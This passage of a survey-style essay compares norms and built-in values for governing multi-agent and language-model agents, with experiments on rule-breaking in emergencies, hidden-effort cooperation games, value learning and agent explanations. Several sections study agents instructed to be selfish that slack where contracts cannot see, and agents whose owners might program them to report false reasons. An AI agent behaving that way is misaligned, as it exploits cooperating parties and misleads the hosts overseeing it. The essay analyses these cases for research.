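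Yehia and colleagues tested the design in a simulated town with ten agents, using four language models from 2024 and running each scenario five times. When a fire broke out in a café, agents using GPT-4o broke a traffic rule to escape in 81% of the relevant decisions. They began obeying the rules again about four time steps after leaving the fire area. Ordinary generative agents, which have memory and planning but none of the PAVE steps, broke the rule in 12% of decisions, and some queued at a red light during the fire. The table gives other results for GPT-4o.

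| Behaviour | PAVE | PAVE without the legitimacy requirement | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeying an officer's instruction to hold back | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Copying jaywalkers when late | 4% | 39% | 58% |

Much of PAVE's advantage over ordinary agents comes from recognising that a fire matters. Ordinary agents rated the fire's importance at 29 out of 100 on average, because their prompt associates importance with unusual social events such as a break-up, while PAVE agents rated its severity at 87. The agents in the middle column provide better evidence that the legitimacy tests have an effect, since they had the same information about the fire as the full version but still copied jaywalkers about ten times as often.

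The officer result is harder to interpret. PAVE agents usually waited when an officer told them to, even when they had judged it legitimate to break the rule, and Yehia and colleagues count this as a success. That is reasonable if the officer knows about a danger ahead, but the same agents would probably also obey an officer who was mistaken. The experiments did not include authorities who disagreed or emergencies whose seriousness was in dispute. Thirty human evaluators gave the PAVE agents' reasoning and behaviour an average of 5.78 out of 7, compared with 3.42 for ordinary agents. These ratings suggest that people found the decisions plausible, but don't establish that they were right.

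### Why incomplete rules leave a loss

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that the problem goes beyond occasional emergencies. If rules cannot distinguish every situation that matters, even the best rules may leave selfish agents with a worse total outcome than they could have achieved. Agents that care about one another can do better. The model has four parts:

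- The world is in one of a finite number of states, each with a positive probability.
- Each agent *i* chooses an action and receives a payoff *uᵢ*, which depends on everyone's actions and on the state. Welfare, *W*, is the sum of all payoffs, and *W*\* is the highest welfare possible in that state.
- A mechanism is any set of fines, rewards, restrictions or recommendations that the host can apply. Some states look the same to the host, so the mechanism has to treat them alike.
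- A prosocial agent maximises *uᵢ* + λ*W*, where λ is greater than 0. A selfish agent has a λ of 0. In a game for two, an agent with a λ of 2 gives the other's payoff two thirds as much weight as its own.

Huang and colleagues call a group of indistinguishable states "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in all of them. For example, if a park's gate cannot distinguish an ambulance on an emergency call from one whose driver is taking a short cut, no fixed rule for ambulances is right in both cases.

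The theorem compares *W*\* with what selfish agents achieve in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. If there are several equilibria, the theorem uses the one with the highest welfare:

cooperation gap of a mechanism = E[*W*\* − welfare in the best selfish equilibrium]

Here E denotes the average over the states. The theorem is that if every available mechanism has some states in which none of the best combinations of actions is an equilibrium, then the gap is greater than zero for all of them.

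In those states, selfish agents fall short of *W*\* even in their best equilibrium. In all other states, they can at most equal it, so the average gap is positive. This gap is at least the probability of the rarest state times the smallest possible shortfall from *W*\*. For example, if these are 0.05 and 2, the gap is at least 0.1.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the theorem is only as strong as the reasons for believing the assumption. Huang and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in two kinds of social dilemma. In the first, an agent can gain by defecting and leave the same evidence as if it had cooperated. Any fine or reward that depends on the evidence is then the same in both cases, so it cannot change the agent's choice. In the second, the host can detect the defection, but the largest penalty it can impose is smaller than the agent's gain.

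The theorem does not apply to a host that can observe everything relevant and set penalties as high as it likes. The May 2026 version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* describes a loss that "no realistic mechanism" can eliminate, while the conference abstract says "no common mechanism". Both claims depend on the paper's assumption about which mechanisms are available. The economists Maskin and Tirole argued in 1999 that a contract does not always need to describe future events. If the parties can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, they may be able to write a contract about payoffs instead. Huang and colleagues respond that other economists have disputed these conditions.

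Prosocial agents close the gap if λ is high enough to make the best combination of actions an equilibrium. They must also know enough about the state to identify that combination, so good values do not help an agent that is as poorly informed as the host. There may also be worse equilibria, and prosocial agents can get stuck in one if they fail to coordinate.

### A game with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues illustrate the argument with two firms whose agents develop software together. Each agent can cooperate or defect, and can make a high or low effort. A contract can punish defection, but nobody can verify effort. They give a formula for the payoffs, based on an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that in the ordinary game both agents receive 18 if they cooperate and 6 if they defect, while a lone defector receives 24 and its partner nothing. The formula then gives these payoffs when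 both cooperate, with the first agent's payoff first:

| | Second agent: high effort | Second agent: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: high effort | 16, 16 | 13, 18 |
| First agent: low effort | 18, 13 | 12, 12 |

Without a contract, two selfish agents both defect and receive 4 each. A large fine for defection makes them cooperate, but high effort from both is not an equilibrium, because either can gain 2 by slacking. One works hard and the other slacks, for a total payoff of 31 rather than the 32 they would receive if both worked hard. The contract cannot correct this because its terms cannot depend on effort.

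A prosocial agent that slacks while its partner works hard gains 2 for itself and reduces the total by 1, so it prefers to work hard if λ is greater than 2. The next table compares pairs of agents at each pair's best equilibrium.

| Agents | No contract | Contract that punishes defection |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 4 and 4 (total 8) | 18 and 13 (total 31) |
| One selfish, one prosocial | 22 and -2 (total 20) | 18 and 13 (total 31) |
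| Both prosocial | 16 and 16 (total 32) | 16 and 16 (total 32) |

In this game, the contract recovers 23 of the 24 units that selfish agents would otherwise lose, and prosociality recovers the last one. The proportion is the same for any payoffs the formula allows. The theorem shows that a gap remains, but it can be small. The gap could be larger in practice, because two selfish agents may not agree on who should work hard, and if both slack, the total is only 24.

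The second row better supports combining rules and values. Without a contract, the prosocial agent gets -2 and its selfish partner gets 22. The contract raises the prosocial agent's payoff to 13, so it loses much less by caring about others.

### Results with language models

Huang and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, in scenarios with this structure. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave a third set neither instruction. The agents played without a contract, with an agreement that nobody enforced, or with a contract that a program enforced. For the Prisoner's Dilemma version, the table shows how often the pair reached the highest-welfare outcome, averaged over the five models.

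| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Be prosocial | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Under enforced contracts, prosocial agents outscored selfish ones by about 60 percentage points. In a simpler version without hidden effort, the difference was only 16 points and could have been due to chance. This supports the explanation that selfish agents slack off where the contract cannot be enforced. The selfish agents cooperated in 82% of cases under enforced contracts but reached the best outcome in only 39%.

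The score exaggerates the loss because an outcome just below the best counts as a complete failure. Selfish agents with an enforced contract received 63% of the payoff that prosocial agents received without one. That is still a large loss, and much greater than one would expect from the game's best equilibrium.

Models given neither instruction (the middle row) did almost as well as prosocial ones once they had made an agreement, even if nobody enforced it. The 60-point difference therefore applies to agents told to be selfish, not to the models' default behavior. It is still relevant to a host, since some owners will give their agents that instruction. The prosocial agents did very well without any contract, but they only met other prosocial agents, so these results do not show whether values are enough in a mixed population.

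In a second experiment, agents repeatedly fished from a shared pond. Making all the agents prosocial instead of none increased the total catch by about 120 units and made the pond last about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 units. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by 28 units when the fish stock grew at a fixed rate, because the models set fishing limits too low and rarely renegotiated them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a better contract was possible in that version, so the result is evidence that these models wrote poor contracts rather than evidence of a limit on what contracts can achieve.

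### Whether a host can rely on prosocial agents

The main objection is that the host of an open system cannot give agents these values or confirm that they have them. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from the models' play without contracts or instructions. It was at least 4.1 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for the other three. In a two-player game, this means GPT-4o gave the other player's payoff at least 80% of the weight of its own, while the other four models gave it little or none. Newer models were not more prosocial, so a host cannot assume that agents will become more considerate as their owners upgrade them.

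Owners also have a reason to send selfish agents. In the game above, a selfish agent that meets a prosocial one without a contract receives 22, whereas two prosocial agents receive 16 each. The more prosocial agents there are, the more often a selfish one can exploit them. Huang and colleagues made their agents prosocial with a prompt, which an owner can quickly change. They also concede that a single selfish agent can cause a shared resource to collapse.

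One proposal is for agents to inspect one another's code for prosociality before working together. This would require access to the agents' internals, which norms were meant to make unnecessary. An owner would have to disclose the agent's prompt and model, then prove that the agent runs on them. Even then, prompting an agent to be considerate does not guarantee that it will be.

Caring about the total does not always improve it, either. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a similar form of altruism was harmful in congestion games, where agents compete for shared routes or other resources. Their theorem doesn't cover these games because what is best for the group depends on what the other agents do, so no action is always cooperative.

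These objections are strong against relying on values instead of rules, but weaker against using both. A host can choose rules that work tolerably well if every agent is selfish, and still benefit whenever some agents are not. The contract in the example does this without needing information about either agent's values. It limits what a selfish agent can take from a prosocial one, and leaves two prosocial agents free to reach the best outcome.

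Justified violations are harder for the host to handle, because a selfish agent can also claim a good reason. Ajmeri and colleagues hold that agents may deviate from norms if they can justify doing so, and that the person or organisation behind an agent remains accountable for it. A host could apply this by checking the facts behind an excuse, such as whether an ambulance had received an emergency call, rather than trying to discover the agent's motives. If there is no evidence to check, the host must either punish some justified violations or excuse some selfish ones.

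### Agents that evaluate their own norms

Montes and Sierra recommended norms partly because a designer can use them without access to the agents. A year after publishing their full method, both co-wrote *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (2023), which proposes putting values into the agents as well. In it, Montes, Osman and colleagues object that earlier systems used values as labels that programmers attach to actions or states. They want agents to understand what a value means well enough to judge norms by it.

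Each agent receives its values as goals that depend on the context, much as in Montes and Sierra's method. An agent can achieve a goal to varying degrees, and a threshold sets the degree it finds satisfactory. In the tax society, for example, an agent with a threshold of 0.9 for equality would want to change the compromise norms, which scored 0.74, while one with a threshold of 0.5 would accept them. An agent with a threshold of 0.3 would see no need for regulation, because the unregulated society scored 0.34.

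The agents then design the norms themselves. They predict the outcome of a set of norms, by formal analysis or simulation, and score that outcome against their goals. Different agents may interpret the same value differently, so they use voting, argument or negotiation to agree on a set of norms for everyone. People still decide what the values mean. An agent that understands what a norm achieves can also decide whether to break it.

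Montes and colleagues still treat norms as the main way to promote values, and still judge norms by their outcomes. However, their proposal loses the advantage of not needing access to the agents, because somebody has to put the goals into every agent. In an open system, the owners would do this, so the norms the agents agreed on would reflect the goals their owners had chosen. An owner who could enter many agents into the system might also be able to control the vote.

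The proposal contains no working system or experiment. It would also require a lot of computation, since every agent might have to run simulations that were already demanding for a single designer. It seems best suited to an organisation that builds all its own agents and wants them to update their rules as conditions change. The host of an open system could use a weaker version, in which agents suggest norms and report how well the current ones serve their goals, but the host decides.

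### Keeping values and norms aligned

If agents can change the norms, and living under norms can change what people value, a good match between norms and values may not last. Ajmeri and colleagues define value-norm equilibrium as a state in which a system's norms align with the values of its members, each of which is a software agent together with the person or organisation it represents. Members can then follow the norms without acting against their values. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, an agent might still gain by breaking a norm.

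A system can be out of equilibrium because members rank values differently, because they do not know their own priorities until they have to act on them, or because the norms ignore some members' values. New members, technology and laws can also upset an equilibrium. Ajmeri and colleagues propose two ways to restore it. In norm revision, the organisation changes its rules. In value reflection, members reconsider their priorities or recognise ones they had missed, and a software agent may consult the person it represents.

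Either process needs a way to measure misalignment, and compliance rates are not enough. If 95% of passengers wear masks on a train, they may believe that masks protect others, or they may only fear a fine, in which case many will stop wearing them when inspections end. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want measures that also account for how fair and burdensome people find a rule. They also want to identify the tipping points at which changing values force a change in the norms, or a norm has a lasting effect on values.

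Norms that change too slowly become outdated, but if they change too quickly, agents don't know what to expect from one another and can't coordinate. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest using control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system stable, to find a suitable rate. They present all this as a research programme and do not yet offer a formula for misalignment or a tested system.

Equilibrium is also not enough to make a society good. If nearly everyone accepts an unjust rule, values and norms are well aligned, and the few who object look like the source of the misalignment. An organisation could even reach equilibrium by persuading its members to value whatever its rules require. Ajmeri and colleagues recognise some of this danger, and say that measures should account for minority values, reflection should not undermine people's autonomy, and some disobedience can be desirable.

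They also propose that agents test the limits of a norm through low-risk violations that promote a value, and explain their reasons. An organisation could then treat a pattern of justified violations as evidence that the norm needs to change. For instance, if ambulance drivers repeatedly have to break the rule against vehicles in the park to save lives, the park can add an exception for emergency calls.

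## What each approach must know about agents and values

To learn that a rule needs an exception, a park's managers have to see drivers breaking it, but they don't have to inspect the vehicles' software. Montes and Sierra rely on this difference when they recommend norms, objecting that value-based reasoning needs "complete access" to the agents. But there are several kinds of access, and a designer can have one without the others.

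### Four kinds of access

Suppose a company hosts an online market for second-hand phones, and the traders bring their own agents. Sellers' agents write listings and bargain with buyers' agents. The host wants the market to be honest, so that buyers learn about defects before they pay. It might need to do four things:

- read an agent's internals, to find out what the agent values or knows;
- change those internals, by rewriting code, retraining a model or adding instructions;
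- observe what the agent does, such as the listings it writes and the phones its owner delivers;
- impose consequences, such as blocking a listing, fining a seller or closing an account.

Building honesty into a seller's agent requires changing its internals. Whoever does this can add an instruction without reading the rest of the program, but then has to test the agent to find out whether the instruction works. The host can't change the agents, and each seller can change only their own, so this approach protects buyers only when sellers choose to make their agents honest.

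With a norm, the host instead needs to observe what sellers do and impose consequences. It can regiment part of honesty by refusing to publish any listing that leaves the phone's condition blank. Because it cannot force sellers to describe the condition truthfully, it also has to inspect some phones or investigate complaints, then fine sellers whose listings were false.

The wording of the norm affects how much access the host needs to the agents. If sellers must disclose every defect they know about, the host has to establish what a seller's agent knew, which may require reading its internals. If the phone must instead match its listing, the host only has to compare the two, though this rule also punishes honest mistakes.

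| Approach | Read internals | Change internals | Observe actions | Impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values in agents' reasoning | Useful for checking | Yes | Only for testing | No |
| Regimented norms | No | No | Yes, before each action takes effect | Yes, by blocking |
| Enforced norms | No, if violations are visible | No | Yes, at least a sample | Yes, by sanctions |
| Norms and values together | Useful for checking | Yes, for agents that receive values | Yes | Yes |

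To impose consequences, the host must also have something it can take away. To collect a fine, it needs a deposit or a payment it can hold back. Closing an account achieves little if the seller can open another under a new name, so the host has to know who is behind each agent, even if it knows nothing about how the agent works.

### Predicting how agents will respond

Even when a host can impose any norm, the best choice depends on the agents. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on both how agents reason and what proportion of them reason in each way. They say this would be analogous to the results of Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2016), in *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process models a series of choices in which each action earns a reward and affects which state comes next.

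*Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, by Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, uses the same kind of model for self-interested agents, which break a norm whenever they expect to gain by it. The model includes the reaction to a violation, so an agent can consider how being caught would limit its later options.

Closing a seller's account is a sanction of this kind. Suppose an honest sale earns the seller 4, hiding a defect earns 10, and the host detects half of all hidden defects and bans the seller. A seller who expects to make *n* more honest sales afterwards earns 4 + 4*n* by being honest now, or 10 + 0.5 × 4*n* on average by hiding the defect. Honesty earns more if *n* is greater than 3. The ban deters an established shop but not someone selling a single phone, so the host needs to know roughly how many sellers of each kind it has.

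Some agents cannot weigh a sanction. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes an earlier design by Meneguzzi and Luck in which the agent follows a prohibition by suppressing the plans that would break it. That agent cannot choose to break a norm, so a fine would not change what it does. A fine also won't change the behaviour of agents that don't take norms into account.

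The best rule depends on the mix of agents. Suppose every seller in the market has one defective phone. Honest sellers disclose the defect. Calculating sellers hide it unless a fine makes that unprofitable. Norm-unaware sellers use a program that copies the manufacturer's description whatever the rules are. Each hidden defect costs a buyer 10. The host can do nothing, or it can inspect a sample after delivery and impose fines, which costs 1 per listing and deters every calculating seller. It can also check every phone before sale, which costs 3 per listing. The table gives the total cost per listing to buyers and the host.

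| Honest, calculating and norm-unaware sellers | No rule | Fines | Checks before sale | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 5%, 0% | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | No rule |
| 45%, 50%, 5% | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Fines |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 6 | 5 | 3 | Checks |

A host that knows nothing about the mix of sellers can check every phone, because that never costs more than 3, while fines could cost as much as 11. Regimentation therefore needs the least knowledge of the agents, although in a mostly honest market the host pays six times as much as necessary. To adjust enforcement more finely, the host needs a model of how sellers respond. It can build one from their past behaviour without reading their code, for instance by trying different fines in different parts of the market. But the model may become outdated when owners replace their agents.

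With norms, the host doesn't need to read or change agents, as Montes and Sierra claim, but it still has to predict what the agents will do.

### Who has access to a language model

A programmer who writes an agent by hand can usually read and change all of it. With an agent built on a language model, several parties each have part of that access. The developer trains the model and can change its weights. The deployer, which in this market is the seller or a firm that supplies sellers' software, writes the model's instructions, called the prompt. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the deployer may never see its weights. The host may be unable to change the weights or write the prompt, and sees only the messages the agent sends.

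Even the developer of a language model cannot read its values from its weights the way a programmer reads a list of ranked values. The developer can train the model to be honest and test it, but a deployer may then tell it to get the highest price by any means. A host who knows which model a seller uses therefore knows something about the agent, but not how it will behave under that seller's prompt.

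Language models do give the host one new advantage: it can tell agents the rules in ordinary words. Older agents needed special machinery for this. In a 2013 paper, Fisher, Hindriks and their co-authors observed that norms help only if agents can reason about them and adapt. Programmers can't write compliance into an agent if they don't know in advance which norms will apply, so the researchers proposed a general mechanism for adapting while the agent runs. A language-model agent can instead read the market's rules when it arrives, without any change to its weights or its owner's prompt, though it may still disregard them.

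### Working out a rule that nobody states

Agents find it much harder to learn a rule from how others treat them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of language models that discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. Two established agents followed an arbitrary rule, such as including a smiley or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". A newcomer, running on the small model Gemma-3 4B, did not know the rule. The established agents shared their reasoning when the newcomer's message followed the rule and otherwise replied only "No response."

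The researchers used 48 such rules, chosen so that the newcomer could not have learned them in training. Over 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion each, the newcomer mostly watched the others at first and then increasingly took part. With only a record of its last ten discussions to learn from, it answered fewer than 30% of questions correctly. It did not approach the accuracy of a comparison agent whose partners always shared their reasoning. Replacing the small model with a much stronger one, a version of Claude Sonnet, did not solve the problem.

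Wynn and colleagues then added a component that studied past discussions and edited the newcomer's messages before they were sent. This helped, but how much depended on the model and the rule. Messages followed the rule 69% of the time when Gemma 4 31B did the editing, compared with about 35% for two other models. Compliance was highest, at 61%, for rules that required adding a symbol or phrase, and only 17% for rules that required an exact number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Small differences in wording could also have a large effect. One version learned to begin messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

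The editing components also copied habits that nobody enforced. If one established agent habitually used a made-up word, for example, the newcomer often adopted it along with the rule. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying a habit left less room for the rest of the message. Children in comparable experiments copy less when copying has a drawback, but the language models kept copying. With the best editing model, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

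Some of this failure may come from the instructions. The researchers told the newcomer to find a way to restart the conversation if others would not engage, but did not tell it that a hidden rule existed. They also told the simplest editing component to make messages consistent with the patterns in past discussions, so they were partly asking it to copy habits. Another component provides better evidence because they told it to find the smallest rule separating accepted messages from rejected ones. It copied less, but it still confused habits with rules.

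These results matter less for norms that a host states outright, such as a phone market's published rules. Wynn and colleagues point out that stating the rule would turn the task into following an instruction. The established agents in the experiment knew the rule because the researchers had told them. But if the host hides a listing without explanation, or buyers stop replying to sellers who break an unwritten custom, a seller's agent has to guess the rule and might copy irrelevant features of successful listings. The host can prevent some of this by naming the rule whenever it imposes a penalty.

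### Where labels and scores come from

Montes and Sierra also object that value-based reasoning needs a lot of explicitly encoded information. Norms reduce this burden less than they reduce the need for access, because the designer still has to write a semantics function or declare which values each norm supports. Both approaches also require someone to decide which values matter more.

In the phone market, the host could measure honesty by the share of phones that match their listings, or by the share of buyers who say nobody misled them. An accurate listing can still mislead, for example by describing a new battery at length and mentioning a cracked screen in the last line. Sellers would probably prefer the first measure and buyers the second. Montes and Sierra leave the choice of measure to the designer. They suggest that future software might turn an abstract value into a score automatically,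 but someone would still have to decide whether to accept that score.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) notes that surveys of people's values are hard to use on a large scale because they need so much human supervision. A program can learn to imitate people's choices instead, but it usually can't explain its behaviour in terms of values. Many different sets of goals can also explain the same behaviour. For example, someone who always buys the cheapest phone may value thrift, or may be unable to afford a better one.

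### Learning value systems from choices

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tries to learn both what each value means and how much different people care about it. The researchers assumed that a society shares the meanings but contains groups with different priorities. They tested the method on 388 Swiss rail travellers, each of whom had made nine choices between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. They assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

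A small neural network for each value gives every route a score, and each group has a weight for each value. A route's total for a group is the sum of each score times its weight. The model then turns the totals for two routes, *A* and *B*, into a probability:

probability of preferring *A* = exp(total of *A*) ÷ (exp(total of *A*) + exp(total of *B*))

Suppose route *A* scores -1 for time, -2 for cost and -3 for comfort, while route *B* scores -3, -1 and -1. A group that weights these values at 0.70, 0.04 and 0.26 gives *A* a total of -1.56 and *B* a total of -2.40, so it prefers *A* with a probability of about 70%. A group that puts nearly all its weight on comfort prefers *B*.

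The program alternates between assigning each traveller to the group whose weights best predict their choices and adjusting the weights and scores to fit the travellers in each group. Its first priority is to get the meanings of the values right, and its second is to find groups that represent their members well and differ clearly from one another. Occasional random changes help it escape poor solutions.

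With everyone in a single group, the learned value system matched 80.7% of a traveller's choices on average. With three groups, it matched 84.5%:

| Group | Travellers | Main weights | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The program had no data on why people were travelling, but the groups made sense. In the time group, 23% were travelling for business, compared with 9% of all travellers, and shopping trips were twice as common in the cost group as overall. The cost group also had a lower average income, so its weights may partly reflect what people could afford.

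Adding groups brings a modest improvement of about one more correctly matched choice for every three travellers. Some improvement is expected because the program can put each person in the group that fits best. A model that ignored values and treated all travellers as one person matched about 96% of the choices. It may have partly memorised them, but the three values, as the researchers defined them, may also have left out something most travellers cared about.

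Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose those definitions without input from the travellers. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and a shorter time between trains, and they generated the training data for comfort from that rule. The program reproduced their definitions perfectly, which shows that it learned what the researchers meant by comfort. In the 28% of cases where a route was better on only one of the two features, the rule did not constrain how the program scored comfort. The researchers suggest that the program may have set these scores in a way that improved its predictions, which could explain why comfort received almost all the weight when there was only one group.

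A later version of the method, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), does ask agents about each value. It extends the method to sequences of actions and asks which of two sequences better serves each value, as well as which the agent prefers overall. The value systems it learned matched 96.8% of new preferences in a simulated fire rescue and 90.8% in a driving simulation. These agents were also simulated, and the researchers gave them preferences of the form that the method assumes. Before the interactive questions began, each agent supplied 600 or 800 comparisons, half of which the researchers kept for testing. Few phone sellers would make so many comparisons. The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, but the buyers and sellers in the phone market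 might not.

This kind of learning could replace much of the work of writing down a seller's priorities, because the seller's agent can observe its owner's choices. The host can observe only what traders do on its own site. It might learn from this how much they care about price or speed, but it would learn less about their honesty, because a seller who successfully hides defects looks the same as one whose goods have none.

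### Reaching agreement when values differ

Once a host knows that traders have different values, it has to decide whose values the norms should serve. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let people disagree about both the meaning and the importance of values. Each agent rates every option under every value, gives each value a weight, and states how far it will concede on the ratings and on the weights. The agents then form groups:

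1. Two agents connect if their ratings and weights are close enough for both of them.
2. Each agent moves towards the positions of the agents it is connected to, while its own original position pulls it back.
3. Agents make new connections or drop old ones as their positions change.
4. When the positions settle, each connected set of agents has one agreed set of ratings and weights.

An agent's loss from changing a rating is ((agreed rating − own rating) ÷ (1 − weight of the value))², so the same change causes a larger loss when the agent cares more about the value. In one example, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1, and weight safety at 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If all four had to agree, the friend who cares most about safety would have the most influence, and the rating with the smallest total loss would be about 3.05, compared with a plain average of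 3.5.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 residents of a Dutch municipality who had evaluated six energy policies. When agents would concede little, the residents formed 45 groups, one large and the rest much smaller, often with a single member. As the limits on concessions loosened, they formed 8 groups, then 3, then 1. With eight groups, one group's favourite policy, supplying sustainable energy to the whole country, was another group's last choice, a conflict that a single agreement would have hidden. In a second test, 36 European countries formed 11, 2 or 1 groups.

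Residents generally ended up closer to their group's agreement than to a single compromise for everyone, but none of them had said how far they would concede. The researchers set the same limits on concessions for all residents, based on how far apart their value systems were, so the number of groups depends on that choice as well as on the residents' views.

The rule for connecting agents can also make an agent concede more than its limit, because it compares agents' current positions with each other, not with their starting positions. Suppose five agents with equal weights rate an option 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each will concede up to 1.5. Each connects to its neighbours on the scale, so all five end up in one group and agree on 2. The agents that started at 0 and 4 have then each conceded 2. A host could fix this by also checking each agent's distance from its original position.

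False reports are a more serious problem in an open market. Under the loss formula, a seller who claims to give a value a weight of 0.9 has 64 times as much influence on its ratings as one who reports a weight of 0.2. An owner could also enter several agents with the same views. To prevent this, the host would have to limit each owner's influence, which would again require knowing who is behind each agent.

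Several agreements are useful if the host can keep the groups apart. The phone market could have one section where sellers guarantee their phones' condition and another where buyers accept phones as they are. But if a buyer from one group wants a phone from a seller in the other, the host must still choose a single rule for the sale.

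## What each approach can explain, and to whom

Whichever rule the host chooses for that sale, the buyer or the seller may object and ask for reasons. They may want an explanation of a single action, such as why the seller's agent turned down an offer. They may want a justification for one of the market's rules. If they suspect that the host favours some sellers, they need a record that an outsider can check. Montes and Sierra describe value-based reasoning as transparent and easy to explain, but their claim fits explanations of single actions much better than justifications or records.

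### Explanations from beliefs, desires and valuings

*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, builds on Bertram Malle's research on how people explain their own behaviour. According to Malle, people explain a choice by citing a desire, a belief or a valuing, which is something they liked or disliked about an action or its result. A BDI agent already has beliefs and desires. Winikoff and colleagues add valuings as preferences between the agent's options, and these preferences can depend on features such as price. A designer could include moral values such as privacy in the same way.

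The explanation comes from the agent's goal tree, which shows how the agent breaks a goal into smaller goals and then into actions. In one example, an agent wants coffee and can get it from three places. The kitchen coffee is free but bad, and the machine needs a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. The coffee in Ann's office is good and free, but available only when Ann is in. The shop's coffee is very good but costs money.

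Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works through a case in which Ann is out, the agent has money, and both staff cards are available. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. Someone then asks why it fetched its own card. To answer, a program searches the goal tree and the record of what the agent did, and collects these factors:

- Desires that the action served. The agent wanted kitchen coffee. The program leaves out the broader goal of getting coffee because it is less informative.
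- Beliefs that made the action possible. The agent had its own card, and a staff card was available for the kitchen machine.
- Beliefs that ruled out other options. Ann was not in her office.
- Valuings. The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and the kitchen to the shop.

The program in *Why Bad Coffee?* can also explain a preference if the designer has recorded the quality, price and distance of each option. It might answer that the agent chose the kitchen despite the poorer coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

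Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, consider this kind of explanation straightforward because a BDI agent reasons with symbols and typically keeps a log of its past mental states and actions. The program can therefore look up most of the factors instead of guessing them. Preferences are an exception. In the basic method, the program reports a preference whenever the agent passed over an available option, even if the agent just took the first plan in its library. The explanation is therefore faithful to what produced the action only if the agent actually chooses by its preferences.

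The program also needs access to the agent. *Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, presents another method that reconstructs a BDI agent's decision from its plans and a trace of its execution. The host of the phone market has neither the plans nor the trace of a seller's agent. The host could ask the agent for its reasons, but the owner might have programmed the agent to send false ones.

### Explaining why the agent did one thing instead of another

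Six factors are a lot for a question about a staff card. People often have a particular alternative in mind, which Winikoff calls the foil, and want to know why the agent did one thing instead of the other. Winikoff's algorithm uses the foil to shorten the answer. It removes:

- desires and conditions that apply equally to the action and the foil;
- beliefs that made earlier actions possible, on the assumption that the person would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising;
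- choices that the agent made before the point in the tree where the action and the foil diverge.

If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation keeps only two of the six factors: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use that card. How many factors are dropped depends on the foil, the alternative the person names. The action and the foil "go to the shop" diverge at the top of the tree, so the same definitions keep all six factors, including the irrelevant preference between cards. If the person doesn't name a foil, the program combines the answers for every valid one.

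Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated goal trees with at least 20 nodes each. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant, even as the full explanation grew longer.

Winikoff then surveyed 161 people and kept the 104 who passed the attention checks and answered consistently. They read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. In one scenario, the robot mixed the ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes and had no mixer, while the contrastive one was only that it had no mixer.

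People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But when Winikoff asked everyone which explanation they preferred, they favored contrastive explanations in two scenarios, full explanations in two, and neither significantly in the other two. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than giving no explanation. In two scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident than people who received none that the system had acted correctly.

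Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust, and that a contrastive explanation can fail if it compares the action with the wrong alternative. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the short contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake in the air. It therefore mentioned the spatula but not that the first side was ready, which may have been what people wanted to know.

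The survey results support short, focused answers. The systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so the survey does not show whether explanations help people notice a bad decision. None of the explanations contained a valuing, so it also does not show whether people benefit from hearing about an agent's values.

### Whether value-based reasons help those who receive them

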